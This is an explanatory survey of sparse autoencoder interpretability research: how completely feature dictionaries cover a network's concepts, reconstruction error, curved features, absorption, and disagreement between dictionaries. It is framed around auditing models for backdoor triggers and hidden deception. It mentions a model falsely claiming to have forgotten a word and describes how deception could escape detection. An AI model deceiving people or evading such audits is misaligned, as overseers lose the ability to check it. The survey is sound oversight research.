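A concept is much more likely to have a latent if it comes up often. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 single-word names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. The counts are imperfect because some names have other meanings ("lead" usually doesn't mean the metal). Common names nearly always had a latent, while most rare ones did not.

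In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A latent is live if it fires at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and about two thirds of the latents in the largest dictionary did not.

| Latents | Live latents | Even chance of a latent at roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | one mention in 1 million tokens |
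| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | one mention in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 12 million | one mention in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If the same share of latents were live as in that dictionary, the total would be nearly 3 billion. The training data would have to grow too, because a concept presumably has to appear some minimum number of times for an SAE to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it would rise by a factor of about 83², or 7,000, for a single layer.

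This extrapolates far beyond three dictionaries of one model. Still, Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

A latent that fires once in a billion tokens would be difficult even to recognise. It has about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test for live latents would almost always classify it as dead.

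### Why rare concepts matter to an auditor

People will probably notice the effects of a constantly active feature in ordinary testing, so an auditor needs the dictionary most for behaviour that those tests miss, such as a response to a backdoor trigger or knowledge of one step in making a particular toxin. The relevant concepts may hardly occur in the text used to fit the dictionary, but they can still matter in practice. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about a thousand times a day in a service that processes a trillion tokens daily.

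An auditor could fit the dictionary to text that contains more of the concepts they are worried about, though they would have to know which concepts to add. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens of the new text, a dictionary with about a million live latents might include it. But it is unclear whether what matters is how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training text or in Sonnet's, because Templeton and colleagues used very similar text for both. If Sonnet never formed a feature for a rare concept, no choice of text for the SAE will produce a matching latent. In the earlier case of refusal, fitting SAEs to different text was enough to fill the gap, which is encouraging.

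In a test on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also found that an SAE fitted to bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. As dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even untrained ones matched the labelled concepts increasingly well, presumably because a larger set of random latents contains more chance matches. An automatic coverage score therefore needs comparing with that of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

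### What the reconstruction error contains

Coverage tests need a list of concepts to look for, but anyone can measure reconstruction error without one. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this error consists of. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and collected about 247,000 activations. For each activation x they computed the error e(x) = x − x̂, then fitted a linear map B (a table of weights, plus a constant) so that

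e(x) ≈ Bx

They fitted B to 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest.

If the dictionary simply lacks some features, a linear map from the activation to the dictionary's error should work well. Suppose three features lie at right angles, an activation has coordinates (a, b, c) along them, and the dictionary has only the first two. The error is then (0, 0, c), a linear function of the activation.

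The map typically explained about half of the variation in the error, though this ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. A linear probe on the activation predicted the error's size better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. The tokens with large errors were also mostly the same for larger and smaller dictionaries.

Engels and colleagues then measured how much of the activation neither the SAE nor the map could explain:

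1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

R² is the share of the variation in x that x̂ + Bx accounts for. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, this nonlinear remainder stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, if the number of active latents per token stayed the same, while the linear part of the error shrank. In some other layers the remainder seemed to fall a little.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. When they fitted a new SAE to each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest. The stronger evidence comes from a better method of choosing the latents' strengths, which reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

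Adding the remainder back improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the remainder's size, so it is not harmless noise. It might stay constant in much larger dictionaries, but that is only a hypothesis.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that, for Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. Training on a narrower subject thus seems to help an SAE find missing linear features, but it doesn't remove the nonlinear error.

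### Features shaped like circles

SAEs may also have trouble because some features are not single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped latents with similar directions in SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and plotted what each group reconstructed. One group produced the days of the week, in order, around a circle. Day number k lies at the angle θ = 360° × k/7, so its position is

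(cos θ, sin θ)

The paper counts these two numbers as one feature. They would be two if some rotation of the axes turned them into parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with two breeds of dog. A circle meets neither condition. If cos θ is known, only two values of sin θ are possible, and rotating the axes leaves the circle unchanged. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also suggest that these models use the circle to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday, by a turn of 103 degrees.

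An ordinary SAE can't have a circle as a single entry, because each entry is a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can still represent one. A few latents can span the plane that contains the circle and fire together for every day, or many latents can each cover a short stretch of it (tiling). Bhalla and colleagues found that in practice SAEs do some of both, and the shape is scattered across latents that make little sense individually. A dictionary could then reconstruct the days very accurately even though a search for one latent per concept finds nothing. They recovered some of these shapes by looking for groups of latents that tend to fire together or tend not to.

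### How a curved feature can use up a dictionary

Tiling creates a further problem for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as dividing a budget of N latents among the network's features. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it gets nᵢ latents, the best division minimizes

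Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), where Σᵢ nᵢ = N

If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature is useless, so a dictionary's N latents represent the N most common features. This matches the pattern in the Sonnet dictionaries.

A curved feature can benefit from many more latents. If eight latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, some points are 22.5 degrees from the nearest latent, and reconstructing them from that latent alone loses 15% of their squared length. With 80 latents, the worst loss is 0.15%, so the gains from adding more become small fairly quickly. Halving the spacing takes twice as many latents on a circle but 2⁷, or 128, times as many on a seven-dimensional surface, so the gains there can continue for much longer.

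Suppose that the most common feature is curved and that n latents reduce its loss to n⁻ᵝ. All the others are single directions, and the ith most common occurs 1/i¹⁺ᵅ times as often as the curved one. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, one more latent for the curved feature lowers the loss by about

β / n¹⁺ᵝ

while the first latent for feature i lowers it by

1 / i¹⁺ᵅ

The best division gives each new latent to either the curved feature or the next rare feature, whichever reduces the loss more, so it stops adding rare features when the two reductions are equal. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and 97 million latents on the curved feature, this happens at about the 3.3 millionth feature. Michaud and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation, where a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features. With these values of α and β, ten times as many latents would cover about 5.4 times as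 many features.

The problem arises when β is smaller than α, that is, when the loss on the curved feature falls slowly compared with how fast features become rare. When β is larger than α, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the dictionary's size.

Michaud and colleagues don't know which case real dictionaries are in, but much of their evidence is reassuring. The SAEs that kept adding latents were reconstructing hollow shapes, in which every point is equally far from the centre. When the strength of the feature also varied, as it seems to in real networks, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in almost the same direction as a neighbour, but the SAEs they examined for Gemma 2 2B had few such latents.

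The days of the week may not form a continuous circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in equal steps in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each step had a small effect on later layers near a day and a large effect between days. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations fell into seven clusters, with few activations between them. Mentioning a time of day shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, though neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. If there are only seven states, seven latents are enough to list them, and the circle has no more points for further latents to represent. Bhalla and colleagues did see the model's answers change smoothly between Wednesday and Thursday, but in a later layer, and Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes near the output. Concepts such as colour and temperature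 are better candidates for continuous features.

Curved features don't necessarily explain the constant part of the error, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that fitting a curve more closely may take more latents, but that this alone doesn't imply some error will remain however many are added.

### Error in newer dictionaries

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The largest of these SAEs have about a million latents, far fewer than Anthropic's largest had in 2024. The accompanying paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), lists among the open problems how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

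Published error figures can also be badly misleading. In many language models a few activations are enormous, and most of the variance lies along a single direction as a result. An SAE can score very well by reconstructing that direction and little else. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, separate the two parts:

E = w·E₁ + (1 − w)·E₂

Here w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, E₁ is the fraction of that share the SAE fails to explain, and E₂ is the fraction of the remaining variance it fails to explain. If w = 0.999, E₁ = 0 and E₂ = 1/3, the total error is only 0.033%.

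Their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B were close to this example. They explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These dictionaries were small, with about 14,000 latents, so larger ones may well do better. But the problem also affects some published SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the total error. For the original Gemma Scope, the two figures are almost the same. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, the ratio is about 99 on unfiltered text but 1.03 without the roughly 0.8% of activations that are extremely large.

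Comparing the 65% or more of variance that the Sonnet dictionaries explained with the 99.96% for Qwen therefore doesn't show that SAEs had almost solved the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities, including unexplained variance and the share of prompts that people judge they can't explain, so the numbers are not interchangeable.

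### Whether an incomplete dictionary is useful

Researchers can reply that an incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Templeton and colleagues compared latents with directions made by subtracting the activations for a few negative examples from those for a few positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most. Steering with the directions also mostly failed, even where steering with a latent worked.

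The latents also revealed things nobody had thought to look for. When Sonnet falsely said it had forgotten a word, a latent for internal conflict was active. Increasing its strength made the model repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. OpenAI likewise did not need a full list of features to discover "misaligned persona" latents, and Bhalla and colleagues mention a case where SAEs helped identify candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

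But comparing latents with directions made from a few examples favours SAEs, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of building probes might do better. SAEs have done worse in other tests. Delisle and Tan tried to edit five latents so that a model switched its choice between "is" and "are", while a control edit left the choice unchanged. When they picked from the 50 latents with the largest effects on the model's predictions, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding latents that partly reconstruct the dominant direction raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%. In Gemma 2 2B the rate was about 64% with or without this exclusion. Rarity can't explain the failures, because few features of English are more common than the difference between singular and plural.

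Lower error doesn't necessarily make a dictionary more useful. Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, which reduced the remaining error for Qwen by a third. But when they used 20 latents at a time to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They also cite a study in which changing the SAE's input improved this kind of classification but made reconstruction worse. So an incomplete dictionary may work as well as a fuller one for some tasks.

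In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says it has given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority, though it hopes other researchers will find the new tools useful.

An auditor may not need a fixed list for concepts they can name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a researcher supplies a concept in words and derives a direction for it from the model's activations. This could help with boroughs, whose names anyone can look up, but it helps less with a danger that nobody has thought of.

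How much completeness matters depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. If the auditor finds a latent for some dangerous behaviour and confirms by steering that it causes the behaviour, gaps elsewhere in the dictionary don't weaken the finding. If the auditor finds nothing, the gaps matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of dangerous feature, and that the auditor would recognise its latent if the dictionary had one. With 60% coverage, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to

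(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9)

or about 4%. If the feature is so rare that the dictionary has only a 5% chance of including it, the same search lowers the chance from 10% to 9.5%.

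## Different dictionaries for the same network

Saying that a dictionary covers 60% of a network's features assumes that there is one correct list of them. Researchers can test that assumption by fitting several dictionaries to the same network and comparing the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no entry breaks down into smaller ones. They doubt that sparse autoencoders produce such a list.

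### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. An added latent that lowers the reconstruction error carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raises the error duplicates information already there. Latents of this second kind can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, which usually reduces the number of latents active per input.

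Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (For directions of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product.) By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, or 43%, were novel compared with the smallest. The other 57% counted as versions of latents already in the smallest dictionary. Adding the novel latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

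One of the novel latents fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the rise for the larger dictionary. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of latents had a match, so chance differences between fits probably explain little of the 43%.

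The shortcut may still count too many latents as novel. An equal blend of two perpendicular latents has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it narrowly counts as a restatement. An equal blend of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel, even if the smaller dictionary contained all three. However, latents below the threshold did tend to reduce the error, which such blends would not normally do.

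### Breaking "Einstein" into parts

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. To test whether such latents were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction using about four parts from a list of 2,304. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

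Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so the test rarely required distinguishing between similar ones, such as Einstein and another famous German physicist. The parts also resembled the latents of a small dictionary fitted to GPT-2 directly. When the researchers replaced the parts with the most similar of those latents, the second SAE rebuilt the arrows only slightly less well.

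However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the arrows. Some of the remaining 45% may be what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. The network could have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to its features for scientists and Germany. In that case, the parts would describe how the network arranges its features, and the network would not necessarily build Einstein out of them.

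### Why merging features lowers the penalty

SAEs have a reason to combine features even when the network keeps them separate. Suppose two features lie along perpendicular directions x and y, each of length 1, and always occur together at strength 1. The activation is x + y. With a latent for each feature, the total strength that the sparsity penalty counts is

1 + 1 = 2

A single merged latent can point along (x + y)/√2, which also has length 1. It rebuilds the same activation with a strength of

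√2 ≈ 1.41

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the merged one has a 29% lower penalty and needs one fewer latent. For n features that always occur together, the strengths total n with separate latents and √n with one merged latent. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could make every direction ten times as long and every strength a tenth as large, which would cut the penalty by 90% and change nothing else. A top-k rule similarly favors merged latents, since a merged latent takes up one of the k places instead of several.

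Merging can pay even if the features sometimes occur apart. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, imagined an SAE with three latents for three features, two common and one rare. The SAE could give each feature a latent. Or it could have latents for x, for y and for the two together, and ignore the rare feature. If x and y occur together on a share p of inputs, the combined latent reduces the training loss by about

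0.59 λp

where λ is the penalty weight. If the rare feature has strength 1 and occurs on a share r of inputs, a latent for it reduces the loss by about

(1 − λ)r

With λ = 0.1, the combination gets a latent instead of the rare feature if the rare feature is less than about a fifteenth as common as the pair. So a dictionary can have enough latents for every feature and still leave some out.

Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and shape, would be enough, but nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" have a lower penalty. The larger dictionary can also be less complete. If the SAE's training data contained no green triangles, it would have no latent for them and no good way to build one from the other eight, whereas the six-latent dictionary could combine "green" and "triangle".

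This is similar to the Martian cells experiments, in which people ended up with either {x, y} or {xy, x, y}. In both cases, the examples encountered affect whether a pair gets its own entry, and two vocabularies can work equally well on familiar examples. But in the experiments, the people themselves had different features, and they later classified some cells differently. When an SAE merges x and y, only the observer's dictionary changes, and the network's later layers may still use x and y separately.

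To find out whether the network treats the pair as a unit, a researcher has to intervene in the network, for example by removing the x part of the activation and checking how the later layers respond to y. If they respond as usual, they use the parts separately. If they respond only when both x and y are present, the network has a feature for the pair.

### Splitting and absorption

The first letters of words are a convenient test of merging because the right answer is always known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used them in *A is for Absorption* to study SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One dictionary had a latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which a concept is spread over several more specific latents. It does little harm here because the two latents together still cover the concept.

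Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, one latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its arrow leaned towards the S direction about a fifth as much as the first latent's arrow, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Deleting it impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other latent. Chanin and colleagues found no significant effect when they deleted only the part of its contribution outside the S direction, which indicates that the latent for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

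The arithmetic of merging predicts this whenever one feature implies another. In a test with artificial activations, Chanin and colleagues made feature A present on 25% of inputs and feature B on 5%, always together with A. With a latent for each, the average total strength is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

The SAE can instead point B's latent along A and B combined, and switch A's latent off whenever B is present:

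0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27

The SAE learned this second arrangement. It had exactly as many latents as features, and it had recovered all the features when they occurred independently.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. For an auditor, absorption could be worse than a missing entry, because the entry exists and looks right. For example, a latent labelled "deception" might fire on most lies but not on false insurance claims, if a latent for insurance fraud had absorbed that part of the concept.

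### Dictionaries fitted from different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much a dictionary depends on the SAE's random starting weights. They trained pairs of top-k SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the matched latents as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoders or decoders, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

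Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 latents fitted to Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents fitted to Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight. Together, the nine SAEs therefore had more than 100,000 latents that appeared in only one of them. These latents were harder to interpret on average, but some, such as one for definite articles in formal and legal language, had very good descriptions.

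This doesn't rule out a correct list. If the network has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each SAE may be finding a different part of the list. Agreement should then improve once dictionaries are large enough to hold most of the list. Paulo and Belrose found that the percentage of shared latents fell as dictionaries grew, but the number of shared latents can rise even as the percentage falls. There were about 14,000 in the smaller Pythia dictionaries and about 39,000 in the larger Llama ones, though the comparison is loose because the models differ.

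The type of SAE matters too. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs did, which may help explain the 94% that Leask and colleagues found. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistency, reports a score of 0.80 for top-k SAEs on language models. This score is the average similarity of matched latents, so it isn't directly comparable to the 42%. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80, but only 60% would pass.

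Delisle and Tan found that, in models whose activations vary mostly along one dominant direction, the latents that mattered most to the network were less reproducible than random ones. They ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

A small example shows why. Let the dominant direction be (1, 0). One latent pointing that way can rebuild it, but so can two latents pointing along

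(½, √3/2) and (½, −√3/2)

each at strength 1, because their sideways parts cancel. The total strength is then 2 instead of 1. An ordinary sparsity penalty discourages this, but a top-k rule doesn't, as long as there are places to spare. Different runs therefore settle on different sets of latents. Deleting one of the two leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and the resulting damage makes the deleted latent look important.

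When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, agreement among the top 50 latents in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The most important latents therefore seem to be largely reproducible. But agreement across whole dictionaries remained at 44–68%, so most of the disagreement must have another cause.

Some of the differences between dictionaries may come from the choice of axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that even when individual latents don't recur across runs, the spaces they span as a group do. Two SAEs might describe the same plane using different pairs of directions. The plane would then be a stable property of the network, while the pair of directions in each dictionary would depend on the random start.

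### When an SAE can recover the true features

Mathematical results give conditions under which a correct list exists and is unique. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most k directions from a list of N. Song and colleagues draw on a theorem that requires two things. First, no two different combinations of up to k directions may produce the same activation, which holds when no direction in any set of 2k can be built from the others. Second, the data must contain a suitable set of

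k × C(N, k)²

examples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of N. Any two lists that meet the first condition and rebuild these examples exactly must then be the same, apart from the order and scaling of their entries.

Song and colleagues tested top-k SAEs on artificial data with 16 features, 3 of them active at a time. The theorem requires about 940,000 examples in this case. With only 50,000, the SAEs' directions had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, so the requirement is stricter than necessary. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time, the theorem requires more than 10³⁶⁰ examples. Real dictionaries may still be unique, but this theorem can't guarantee it.

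Tang and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether training will find the true features when they exist. They assume that the features are independent, rarely active and nearly perpendicular, and that there is at least one latent for each. A dictionary of the true features then has a reconstruction error of the order of

(1 − S)M²

where S is the share of inputs on which a feature is absent and M is the largest overlap between two directions. If S is 0.999 and M is 0.1, this is about 0.00001.

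Training can nevertheless get stuck at a much worse solution. For example, an SAE might have two latents, only one of which can be active at a time, to represent two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first latent fires for both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never fires, the squared error is half of each feature's squared length. No small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces this error. Paulo and Belrose likewise attribute the disagreement between SAEs trained from different random starts to the many solutions where training can settle.

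Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to already known directions, which improved recovery in their experiments. However, real features violate the assumption of independence. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" implies the feature for "starts with S". Tang and colleagues show that such hierarchies can themselves cause training to get stuck in patterns like absorption.

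The resulting dictionary also depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design works only for concepts arranged in a certain way. An ordinary ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary in activation space. If one concept has a strength of about 1 along some direction and another has a strength of about 3, a latent that detects the first along that direction will also fire on the second.

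A top-k SAE relies on the assumptions that concepts differ in angle and that they all need the same number of latents. If k is 2, a one-dimensional concept gets one latent too many, and a concept that varies in five independent ways gets three too few. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE that avoids both assumptions, and it found concepts that the standard types had missed. They don't expect any one design to suit every network, so adding more features to a dictionary from a single design may never make it complete.

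### Whether a network uses a list at all

All of this assumes that the network computes with some list of features. Researchers have plenty of evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions. Enumerative safety depends on the much stronger claim that a network represents everything it uses in this way, and that each direction has a simple meaning. Interpretability researchers call this the strong feature hypothesis.

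An SAE's latents may not match the variables a network uses. Suppose a network draws whatever animal the user names. Its early layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw the picture from those numbers alone. An SAE fitted to the later layers would probably find latents for giraffes and elephants instead, and a bigger one might add a latent for fat giraffes. Training can favor these latents if it penalizes total latent strength. If the fifty variables lie along perpendicular directions and each has strength 1, separate latents have a total strength of 50, while a single latent for the resulting animal needs only √50, or about 7.

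However, the later layers have no feature for giraffes. Setting the fifty variables to suitable values would make the network draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. A list of those variables would already be complete, which a list of animals could never be, however long it grew.

Other things a network uses might have no simple meaning. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nothing in the input or output corresponds to it. A chess program may prefer a move because a long search favoured it, with no single activation containing the reason. Similarly, a language model might deceive people because many small tendencies add up, with no feature that represents deception. An auditor with a perfect dictionary could then still miss the deception.

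The drawing network is a somewhat unfair stand-in for a language model because it does only one thing. A language model does thousands of things, most of them irrelevant to any given text. Its variables for drawing animals would be inactive while it was correcting a spreadsheet, so fifty variables that always activate together would still be sparse across all its inputs. A dictionary also has a limited number of latents. Using a thousand of them for animals would leave fewer for everything else, which somewhat favors keeping the fifty variables.

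### The case for a single list

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the best defence so far of the idea that there is one list of features to find. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few atomic features. They prove that, under certain conditions, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries at once.

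Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person has to describe a tree alone, which takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better. The proof therefore requires features to occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. They acknowledge that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together.

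They also prove that small dictionaries recover the most common atomic features and that larger ones recover more. Suppose the ith most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/iᵅ, with α greater than 1. The number that a dictionary of m latents is guaranteed to recover then grows at least as fast as

m^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 2, a dictionary has to be four times as large to double the guaranteed number. SAEs did much better than this in simulations.

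To test the theory, Peng and colleagues fitted SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents to two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. SAEs fitted to different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median overlap was 1% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most.

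Peng and colleagues also predicted that general features lost through splitting should return in larger dictionaries. They checked this with a latent for text that starts with "a". The table gives the percentage of inputs starting with "ab", "ap" and "as" on which the best such latent fired:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
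| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over much of the general latent's role. The largest dictionary had both the general latent and the specific ones. It was also allowed four times as many active latents per text, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries just as many. Much of the splitting therefore seems to come from limiting active latents too strictly.

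Chanin and colleagues are less hopeful, because changing the size and sparsity of their dictionaries never removed absorption completely. They studied SAEs on the inner layers of language models, where Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions. In the embedding models, rare latents were also less likely to persist than common ones, so agreement is weakest for rare latents, where an auditor needs it most.

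A latent that recurs in many dictionaries may still not be a feature the network uses. Any dictionary for the drawing network could have a latent for giraffes if its training data contained enough of them. The uniqueness theorem would be a reason to prefer the fifty variables only if they occurred in every combination, and real animals cover a tiny fraction of them. A researcher could find out whether the network uses the giraffe latent or the fifty variables by setting the variables to a combination that no animal has and looking at what the network draws.

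## Individual neurons as a finite list of features

Every dictionary discussed so far came from training a second network, and two such dictionaries can differ for the same model. The model's own neurons form a fixed, finite list, because its designers choose the number of neurons before training and further training adds none. If every neuron had one meaning, a table of neurons and their meanings would be a complete feature dictionary, and the network could gain a new feature only by changing what an existing neuron means.

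Researchers mostly gave up on treating individual neurons as the list of features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

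### What a neuron reads and writes

A language model's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running total, which is a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 numbers, and the 32 MLP layers have 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all.

Each neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and an output vector, v. If x is the running total after some rescaling, the neuron's activation is

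a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and the neuron adds a·v to the running total. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, close to zero for strongly negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones, so g works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7 and the neuron adds the opposite of v. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation has a size of only 0.3. So a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call these its two poles.

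The inputs that activate a neuron can seem unrelated even when its effect on the model's output is consistent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that fires for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

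To find out what an output vector contributes, Shone and Dunlap used a method called the J-lens, from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, a researcher nudges the running total at one layer, records how the final layer responds, and averages the response over many texts. The result is a table of weights, J. If rₜ is the readout vector for token t, the vector v gets a score for that token of

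rₜ · (Jv)

The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what v makes the model more likely to output. But J is an average, so this reading can be wrong in contexts where the later layers respond unusually.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known example of a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that helped make it famous. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an informal essay published in October, reinterprets the neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while round shapes reduce its activation.

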